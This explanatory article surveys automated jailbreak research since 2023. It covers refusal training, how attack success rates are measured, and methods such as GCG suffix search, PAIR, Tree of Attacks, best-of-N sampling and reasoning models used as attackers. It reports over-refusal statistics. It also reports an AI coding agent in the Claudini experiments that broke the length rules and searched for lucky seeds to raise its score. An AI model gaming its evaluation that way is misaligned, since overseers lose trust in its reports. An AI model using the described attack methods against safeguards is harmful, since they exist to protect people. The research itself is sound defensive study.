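# Automated jailbreaks and developers' defences since 2023, and what they show about refusal training

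## What are refusal training and jailbreaks, and how is an attack's success measured?

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer people's requests. Refusal training is the fine-tuning that teaches it to decline harmful ones, either from example answers or through a reward. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer meant to withhold. People began trading hand-written jailbreaks online soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. From 2023, researchers built programs to find jailbreaks automatically, and developers responded with more training, filters around the model and monitoring of accounts. Claims about whether attackers or developers are ahead mostly rest on one statistic, the attack success rate, but two studies can report very different rates for the same kind of attack on the same model.

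### How a model learns to refuse

Every chat model starts as a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Pretraining does not reward the model for refusing requests. Meta chose not to strip toxic pages from the training text of Llama 2, its open-weight model of July 2023 (anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model). *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a model trained on hate speech is better at classifying it, and that heavy filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data. The model therefore learns any potentially harmful information before refusal training begins.

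The training starts with examples. Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour. Each prompt combined a risk category (crime, hateful or self-harming activity, or unqualified medical or financial advice) with a style of approach, such as role play, false premises, misspelling or a language other than English. The annotators then wrote the answer the model should give, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the pairs. After a few thousand demonstrations, the model's safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

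In RLHF, people compare several answers to one prompt and pick the best. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used this method to train for both qualities. Crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness in some sessions and attacked the model to test its harmlessness in others. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept the human feedback on helpfulness but used a language model to judge harm.

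The two goals pull against each other, since a model that refused everything would be perfectly harmless. Meta trained one reward model for safety, R_s, and one for helpfulness, R_h, and switched between them:

R = R_s, if the prompt carried a safety tag or R_s fell below 0.15

R = R_h, otherwise

It subtracted from this a penalty for drifting too far from the pre-RLHF model. On Meta's safety test, the 0.15 cut-off flagged 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. So if nobody had tagged a prompt, many unsafe answers to it could still earn a reward for helpfulness alone.

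Refusal training can lead to over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests. Meta held its helpfulness data at about 0.9 million samples and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 0.1 million. Safety scores improved sharply and average helpfulness hardly changed, but the model also refused more harmless prompts. With all the safety data included, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much higher share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety, and that balancing safety against false refusals was harder with the smaller model.

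Some later benchmarks measure both errors together. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime with harmless prompts on similar topics. Among models of 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 12.96 out of 100 but refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74.39 and refused 0.49%. OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 16.01 and refused 7.42%, so the trade-off between the two errors varies between models. The lowest risk score on the leaderboard has since fallen to 8.24.

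OpenAI has meanwhile changed what it rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the older approach as a choice between full compliance and outright refusal, driven by the user's apparent intent. They show its weakness on o3, which refused a request for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance and supplied the same details when the request read like an engineering exercise. For GPT-5 the reward became

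r = h × s,

where h scores how helpful the answer is and s how well it keeps to the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. A severe violation earns nothing, however useful it is. An unexplained refusal earns little either, so the model does best by giving whatever general help the policy allows, or by declining with reasons and alternatives. In a controlled comparison on roughly 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the new reward made answers to dual-use requests safer (requests that look legitimate but could do harm if the answer is detailed enough). On openly malicious requests it left safety about where it was.

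### The hand-written jailbreaks of 2022 and 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Their paper, *Do Anything Now*, is named after the best-known family of jailbreaks, usually shortened to DAN, in which the user asks the model to play a character bound by no rules. Other prompts claimed special privileges for the user, set the request inside a fictional world, or tried to override the developer's instructions with new ones. The jailbreak prompts were long, averaging 555 tokens. Most of the 803 accounts that shared them posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for over 100 days. Five prompts reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

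Those rates need careful interpretation because the attacks worked best on topics that aren't people's main worry about jailbreaks. The test questions covered 13 areas of OpenAI's usage policy, and across six models the success rate was highest for political lobbying, followed by legal opinions.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the collected prompts fell below a 10% success rate. Shen and colleagues then changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, and their success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The original prompts were a static attack, which is fixed in advance and runs unchanged against every defence. The reworded prompts are closer to an adaptive attack, which someone designs or adjusts against a particular defence. A defence that stops only static attacks may do little more than block known prompts.

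The same episode suggests why researchers turned to automation. A published prompt stops working once the developer responds to it. Writing a replacement takes time and creativity, and comparing ten models takes hundreds of new attempts on each. A program can keep rewording a prompt until the model complies, as long as it has some measure of how close each version is to succeeding.

### What an attacker has to work with

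That signal depends on the attacker's access to the model. White-box attackers have the model's weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model, and can compute gradients. These show how changing each input token would shift the probability of a harmful answer, and gradient search relies on them. Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for the next tokens, so an attacker without the weights can see that a new wording made a compliant opening slightly more likely, even though the model still refused. Black-box attackers who see only replies must judge progress from the text, where a vague partial answer suggests they are getting closer. A bare notice that the system has blocked the request gives the least information, one bit per attempt.

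Attacks are possible even with little access to the model. Best-of-N jailbreaking samples variations of a request until one works, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) lists among the method's strengths that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model's internal workings. In a transfer attack, attackers develop a prompt on a model they have a copy of and then try it on one they don't.

Successful attacks also differ in scope. One harmful answer to one question may be luck, or may come from a gap in how the model handles that question. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. It is far more useful to somebody with a long project, who would otherwise have to search for a new jailbreak at every step. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a first framework for rating a jailbreak's severity.

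### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack gets a harmful answer, within a stated number of attempts. Take n requests, up to K attempts at each, and a judge that marks every response as a success or a failure:

ASR = (requests with at least one success in K attempts) / n

As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, this counts requests and not attacks, whatever the name suggests.

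The judge that needs the least computation searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a success. Another language model can also serve as the judge, which takes more computation. It reads the request and the response and gives a verdict. A rubric breaks the verdict into narrower questions. For example, Scale AI had experts write four to seven yes-or-no questions for each request to establish whether the response contains usable detail, and a panel of three models votes on each question.

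Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how much the choice matters. Their rubric gives each response

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply with nothing specific or convincing in it scores zero, the same as a refusal. Five hired labellers rated responses to 17 jailbreaks, 1,361 responses in all, and Souly and colleagues compared their median ratings with those of automatic judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on average. A GPT-4 judge from earlier work overstated it by 0.208 and the StrongREJECT rubric by 0.012. Phrase matching did not even get the order right: its ranking of the jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated with the human ranking at −0.394, which means that it tended to favour the weaker attacks.

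Yong and colleagues claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and found the full responses generally vacuous or incoherent. Later tests had the same problem. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran translation attacks on three small open-weight models. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase matching, but 2.7% when measured by a judge model that followed the StrongREJECT criteria. For one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

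Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests put to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and to harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. Neither model had reason to refuse, but the jailbreaks that best suppressed refusals in ordinary chat models tended to lower answer quality the most.

The models of 2024 were still vulnerable, even though loose scoring had exaggerated how well most individual jailbreaks worked. An attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks and kept the best response to each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B.

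The requests were another source of noise. In the popular early set AdvBench, 24 of the 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. Two shared tests from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, were designed to standardise the whole procedure. HarmBench includes a classifier, fine-tuned from Llama 2, that labels whether a response shows a specified harmful behaviour. JailbreakBench provides a workflow for running attacks and, as *JailbreakEval* (2024) notes, guidelines for submitting them, so that others can reproduce the results. JailbreakBench's judge is a prompted language model that gives one overall verdict.

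These judges are better than phrase matching but still far from exact. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels, running all but HarmBench's on the same underlying model. On 400 responses, HarmBench agreed with people 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. JADES, a newer method that splits each request into weighted sub-questions, reached 92.3%, though that dataset came from the same work as JADES. On a second, harder set that left out plain refusals, people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that JailbreakBench's judge reported.

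Such errors weigh more as models improve. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where a is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. JADES had the lowest FPR on Mu's 400 responses, 5.8%. If that figure carried over to a system that truly gives way on 1% of requests, the measured rate would come out between 6 and 7%, and most of it would be judge error.

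### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability 0.99^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is about 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. A developer can therefore truthfully report a 1% success rate per attempt on a request that an attacker who tries 500 times will almost certainly get answered.

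Comparisons between jailbreaks go wrong when they ignore the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a result in which Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival, gradient-based method. Huang's method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising to the judge, while the rival generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random, and got at least one response that the judge counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with a similar but not identical judge. However, the requests were a weak test of refusal. In the original survey, 31% of them succeeded on this model on the first attempt, and some, such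 as a request for tips on adult dating apps, were not harmful.

Assuming that attempts succeed independently at a fixed rate is a simplification, first because requests differ. If half the requests in a test set break 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts break only 43% of the set and no number of attempts can break more than half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow gains in real data to this kind of spread, in which many requests have success rates close to zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the unknown rates with a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The expected share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For large N, that share shrinks roughly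 as N^(−α), far more slowly than the 0.99^N that a uniform 1% rate would give.

Attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) treats this condition as central to any best-of-N figure. Sending the same prompt 100 times to a model that always returns the same answer amounts to a single attempt. Adaptive attackers, by contrast, learn from each failure, so their later attempts may be better than their early ones. A developer can also end the series long before the hundredth attempt by closing the attacker's accounts.

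A prompt that works once may not work again. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that resending successful text prompts at an ordinary randomness setting produced a harmful response only about 30% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore uses a stricter count, which treats a request as jailbroken only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p^k. One success is enough for someone who wants a single document, so the stricter count matters mainly for people who need dependable help over weeks.

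The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, over 100 independent attempts it will wrongly count about 63% of the requests as successes. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 100 times each, without a jailbreak. After one attempt, none had succeeded by any of their three judging methods. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. The model is old and small, but even the lowest figure came from repeating the requests alone.

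## How do programs find jailbreaks automatically?

Sending the same harmful request a hundred times, as Nguyen and colleagues did, is among the crudest automated attacks. Most attack programs that researchers have built since 2023 choose each new attempt based on earlier ones. The first successful programs needed access to the target model's weights, but later ones needed only its replies. In 2026, researchers used coding agents to improve the attack programs themselves.

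### Gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack of which researchers have since published more than 30 variants. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens that usually reads as gibberish. The program looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. For a request x and a suffix s, it minimises

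L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where y is an affirmative opening that restates the request. A chat model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. The opening has to restate the request because the search could otherwise settle on a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke, and the model would agree to that too.

Automated search is difficult because text comes in discrete tokens. Someone attacking an image classifier can shift every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but a token can only be replaced with another whole token. Testing every possible replacement would take too long, because a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single replacements at each step.

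GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Each input position can be represented as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the current token. The gradient of L with respect to that list roughly estimates how much swapping in each token would lower the loss. The program keeps the most promising tokens for each position, picks several hundred swaps from them at random, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, and makes the best swap. It then repeats the process with new gradients. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance at each step and tried swaps only there. GCG made the open-weight model Vicuna output 88% of the target harmful strings exactly, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

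The same procedure can produce a universal suffix. Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A single suffix then worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84 of 100 to the smallest Llama 2 chat model.

Running GCG takes specialised hardware. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) estimated that it needs about 256,000 queries per request, or nearly two hours on a data-centre graphics chip.

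Even when the program attacks a model directly, reported success rates vary widely between research teams. With a separate suffix for each request, Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, while *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reported 20% and Chao and colleagues reported 2%. The three teams used different requests and judges. Chao's team chose Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, because it rarely labelled a failed attack as a success, but in their own check it also missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators identified.

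Liao and Sun found another reason for GCG's failures on Llama 2. The loss averages over the whole target opening, so it can be low even when the first token remains unlikely. The model then starts with a word such as "Sorry" and continues with a refusal. For each request, the search also discarded thousands of suffixes that had a higher loss but would have worked. When Liao and Sun kept every candidate and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 20% to 77%, partly because this allowed many more attempts.

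AmpleGCG is a language model trained on successful suffixes that GCG had found but discarded. It writes suffixes for requests it has not seen before, producing 200 in about four seconds. Most of the attack's computation happens once, during training. With 200 tries per request, AmpleGCG got Llama 2 to comply with 99% of 100 test requests, and with 50 tries, 83%. Running GCG separately on the same requests took 122 hours.

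### Do the suffixes transfer?

GCG needs a model's weights, so it can directly attack only open-weight models. To reach closed models, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two open-weight families, and tested whether they also worked on closed ones. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of several suffixes worked. It succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a suffix. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

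Later tests of suffixes that had worked on Vicuna found much less transfer to GPT-4. Chao and colleagues ran one, and *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reported another.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, any of several suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% (Claude 2) |
| Zou and colleagues, better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0% (Claude 2) |
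| Chao and colleagues, suffixes from Vicuna | 57% | 4% | 0% (Claude 2) |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, suffixes from Vicuna | 8% | 0% | 0% (Claude 3 Opus) |

Part of the gap in success rates comes from Zou and colleagues' more generous testing. They optimised each suffix over many requests, raised their success rate by trying several suffixes, and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues counted only responses that received full marks from a GPT-4 judge.

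Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG, or that text without natural meaning transfers poorly between models. The first suggestion doesn't fit OpenAI's models well. The GPT-4 version that Mehrotra's team tested dates from June 2023, a month before Zou and colleagues published GCG. OpenAI might have acted on the early warning, or changed something around the model. But Chao's team found far more transfer to GPT-3.5 than Mehrotra's team did, despite testing a later version, and steady updates against GCG should have had the opposite effect.

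Similarity between models probably matters more. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest this may be why the suffixes they found using Vicuna worked best on OpenAI's models. They also found that suffixes transferred less well when the search ran too long, which suggests the
suffixes were fitting quirks of the models used in the search.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the most recent evidence, on the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes optimised on a small Qwen3 model succeeded about 22–30% of the time on Qwen3 models with 235 billion parameters, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7% for a universal suffix.

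How well suffixes transfer also depends on the direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes from a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a less thoroughly aligned Qwen model than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. Attackers usually need the harder direction, from a weakly protected model to a strongly protected one. Copying suffixes from open models therefore looks like a minor threat to current closed models.

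Suffixes have transferred more reliably between requests than between different developers' models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model, each optimised for a single request. Most worked on at least 2% of 741 test instructions, and some worked on far more. Someone with access to a model's weights can therefore reuse their best suffixes on new requests.

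### Filters for unnatural text

GCG's gibberish gave defenders an obvious signal. A language model can score how surprising a text is by its perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

where n is the number of tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings of tokens score high, so a filter can reject any prompt above a threshold. Chao and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among their plain test requests. GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%. They also tried SmoothLLM, a defence that sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the responses. This cut the rate to 5%, since a finely tuned suffix rarely survives random edits.

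Neither test involved an attacker who adapted to the defence, because Chao's team had generated all the prompts against undefended models. Liao and Sun adapted their attack by lengthening the readable part of the prompt, which lowers the average surprise per token, and reported an 80% success rate against perplexity filters. A perplexity filter takes little compute and stops anyone who reuses published suffixes, but it is weak against an attacker who knows it is there.

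### GCG on newer models

Some of GCG's early reputation came from loose judging of responses. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) ran GCG as a baseline on four open models. On one of them, Marcoroni, 95% of responses contained no refusal words, but a judge model rated only 50% as harmful. On Vicuna, the judge model rated 77% as harmful, while 73% contained no refusal words, because some responses combined harmful content with a disclaimer that the word search counted as a refusal.

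Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the attack on newer models with GPT-4o as the judge. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 4.0% with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. On harmful coding requests, its success rate against GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the attack better, but their results can't establish this because the three models came from different developers, who also trained them differently. They also ran a short search, evaluating less than a tenth as many candidates as Zou and colleagues did.

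A stronger search does much better on a closely related model. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 existing methods on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The aim was to make it label harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as safe. I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of them. Attackers who have the weights and enough computing power can therefore use gradient search against a 20-billion-parameter model.

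### A language model as the attacker

Chao and colleagues replaced the gradient with a second language model. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only black-box access. An attacker model receives the harmful goal and writes a prompt meant to achieve it. The target answers, and a judge checks whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, writes down what to improve, and tries again. The target sees each new prompt without the earlier ones, so the failed attempts can't make it more likely to refuse.

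The prompts are written in ordinary language, and many resemble the hand-written jailbreaks of 2022 and 2023. Chao's team instructed the attacker model to use role play, logical appeals or claims of authority. The role-play instruction produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna.

PAIR's success rate was 88% on Vicuna, 73% on Google's Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. It was only 4% on Llama 2, and 3% and 0% on two early Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute these low rates to extensive safety fine-tuning. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. A success took 10 queries on average with Vicuna, 24 with GPT-4 and 56 with Llama 2, so the "twenty queries" of the paper's title are a rough guide at best. These averages leave out the requests on which the attack failed.

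Refinement contributed less to PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) than the name suggests. The method ran 30 separate conversations per request, each with at most three rounds, and most jailbreaks came in the first or second round. In very long conversations, the attacker model began to repeat itself. Much of the gain over a single attempt seems to come from trying many different opening ideas.

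Mehrotra and colleagues built on PAIR in Tree of Attacks with Pruning. At each round the attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt, so the attempts branch like a tree. An evaluator model deletes revisions that drift from the original request, and the program sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the responses, and only the ten best prompts go into the next round. Mehrotra's team compared the two methods on 50 requests, using GPT-4 as the judge.

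| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | Tree of Attacks: success | Tree of Attacks: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

Branching accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra's team reran this version 40 times per request so that the number of queries was fair. When the team instead removed the pruning of off-topic prompts, the success rate fell only to 72%, but the average number of queries more than doubled.

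Both methods almost always failed on Llama 2, which GCG had broken most of the time in Zou's tests. A model can evidently learn to refuse most readable jailbreaks and still comply when given strings that no person would write. Defences aimed at gibberish have the opposite weakness, because they can miss readable jailbreaks. The perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success only from 88% to 81% on Vicuna and from 48% to 40% on GPT-4, although it reduced it from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5. Readable prompts also transferred between models more easily. Of the prompts that succeeded on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's.

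### Simple search and sampling

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion showed in 2024 that a program could jailbreak leading safety-trained models without gradients or a capable attacker model. They fitted a fixed template to the target and improved it by search. *Claudini* cites this work in arguing for adaptive attacks. Researchers had already learned the importance of such attacks from work on image classifiers.

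A program can adapt to a target simply by choosing from a list of known jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) does this with bandit algorithms, which try different jailbreaks, track which ones succeed, and use those more often while still sampling the others. To imitate a target whose developer had already trained against the best-known attacks, the researchers removed the 60 strongest jailbreaks and kept the 10 weakest. Averaged over 15 models, the bandit algorithms still reached a success rate of about 50%, compared with about 20% for choosing without any learning. Fixing a model's worst known weaknesses therefore protects it less against an attacker who can find out which others remain.

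Best-of-N jailbreaking does without feedback as well, since its variations of a request are random changes to the characters. (Many-shot jailbreaking, another simple method, fills a long prompt with examples of compliance.) *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found that success rises with the number of attempts N along a regular curve,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. With the illustrative values a = 3 and b = 0.3, one attempt per request succeeds 5% of the time, 100 attempts 47% and 10,000 attempts 83%. When the success rate is near 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so the law implies that this share shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. The curve fitted text, image and audio attacks well enough to forecast a long attack from a tenth of the samples.

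Such forecasts would let a developer estimate the risk from a determined attacker without making every attempt, as long as the law holds beyond the measured range. *Escaping Alignment* argues that it doesn't quite. Its model gives each request a fixed barrier, α, and each random variation of the request an additional barrier, η. A single reply is then harmful with probability

p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T)),

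where T is the randomness setting of the model's output. Variations differ in how much they add, so some make a given request easier to get through than others.

Averaging over the variations gives each request its own success rate per attempt. In this model, the logarithms of those rates follow a bell curve across requests. A fixed exponent b requires a fatter tail of almost unbreakable requests, like the one the Beta distribution produces. With the bell curve's thinner tail, the exponent slowly rises as attempts accumulate, and the last requests are broken sooner than the power law predicts. A developer who extrapolated from the first hundred attempts would therefore underestimate how many requests are broken by the ten-thousandth. There is a hint of this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where attacks on GPT-4o succeeded slightly more often than the power law predicted.

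A statistical model with five parameters, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted the results of 10,000 variations. The evidence comes only from open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of it involved adding random noise to the language model's numerical representation of the input, which requires white-box access. A smaller test that changed characters instead supported the same statistical structure. The statistical model doesn't apply to GCG or PAIR, because their attempts depend on one another.

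*Escaping Alignment* also offers an explanation for reports that failures start to fall exponentially at very large N. Because a test set is finite, eventually only its hardest requests remain. Each has a fixed chance of breaking, so from then on failures decline as they would for a single request. A larger test set would delay this shift.

Other researchers explain the curve by how strongly each variation disguises the request. *Babel* (2026) generated 7,200 variations per request and found that their degree of disguise roughly followed a bell curve, so a longer series is more likely to include an extreme one. In both this account and the barrier model, repeated attempts succeed because they vary. *Depth, Not Breadth* proposes checking for this variety by dividing the number of distinct responses by N. In the paper's main experiments, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. The paper also gives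 a more practical measure of the attacker's effort than the success rate. If k of M recorded attempts succeeded, an attacker drawing them in random order would reach the first success after (M + 1)/(k + 1) attempts on average. For nine successes in 10,000 attempts, that is about 1,000 queries.

Best-of-N sends thousands of garbled versions of one request, which a developer who monitors accounts would easily notice. It is therefore most useful against open-weight models and against interfaces where nobody tracks the number of requests.

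### Attackers that reason

PAIR and Tree of Attacks needed carefully designed programs around the attacker model. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used a much simpler setup in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave four reasoning models (models that work through a problem in a hidden scratchpad before they answer) a system prompt with a harmful goal and a list of persuasive strategies. Each attacker then held a separate ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models for every one of 70 harmful requests. The targets kept the whole conversation in context, so the attacker could begin with small talk and escalate gradually.

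Three judge models scored every response from 0 to 5, and a response counted as a success only if it scored a 5, meaning it gave detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the least resistant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave such instructions for only about 4% of them.

Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Other authors have repeated the figure as if it described a typical attack. The results for each target model are more informative because they vary widely, though they also pool several conversations per request. With all four attackers combined, 90% of the requests succeeded on DeepSeek-V3, 61% on GPT-4o, 34% on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.86%, or two requests, on Claude 4 Sonnet.

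The attackers flattered the target or built rapport in about 85% of their messages, and claimed an educational or research purpose in about 69%. They mostly followed the strategies in their instructions and invented few of their own. The result was new because the attack took so little skill, since one prompt to a publicly available model replaced both the expert and the search program. For this reason Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train reasoning models to refuse to attack other models, as well as to resist attacks themselves.

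### Attackers that learn

Training can turn even a small model into a capable attacker. In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes a prompt and receives a reward if the target produces the desired behaviour. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to make similar prompts more likely. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes "investigator agents" that Li and colleagues trained in this way. The agents discovered readable strategies such as repetition, and those with only 1 billion parameters jailbroke much larger models. As with AmpleGCG, most of the computation happens during training, before the attack.

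In 2026 researchers began using learning to improve the program that generates the prompts instead of the prompts themselves. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that contains a complete jailbreak strategy. A separate test script runs the program against several targets and has three judges score the responses, and the agent's edit is kept only if the score improves. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which targets and the judges' reasons, so it has far more information than a score alone would provide.

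*Claudini* applied the same loop to gradient search. It gave coding agents the code and results of 33 published attacks, a fixed computation budget and the task of inventing a better algorithm. Claude Opus 4.6 ran two independent series of 100 experiments against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, developing its algorithms on one harmful request. The best algorithms from the two series succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

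The second experiment was a harder test of generality. The agents developed algorithms for making small models output random tokens, a task unrelated to harmful requests. The researchers then ran the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack only had to make the model output one chosen word, and it succeeded in all 50 cases. The best existing method succeeded in 82%, after automatic tuning of its settings. The algorithm transferred to the new model but generated each suffix specifically for its target. This avoids the weakness that limited GCG against closed models, but the attacker still needs the target's weights.

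Most of the progress came from combining published tricks and adjusting their settings. Both agents tested without the library of earlier attacks did far worse. The agents also cheated at times. One Claude run began to use longer suffixes than the rules allowed and to search for lucky random seeds, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out requests. Even so, the experiments weaken any claim of robustness based on tests against existing attacks with default settings. *Claudini* argues that a new defence should at least survive this kind of automated research before anyone calls it robust. That seems a reasonable standard for open-weight models, where every attacker has the access the method needs.

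### Do stronger models make stronger attackers?

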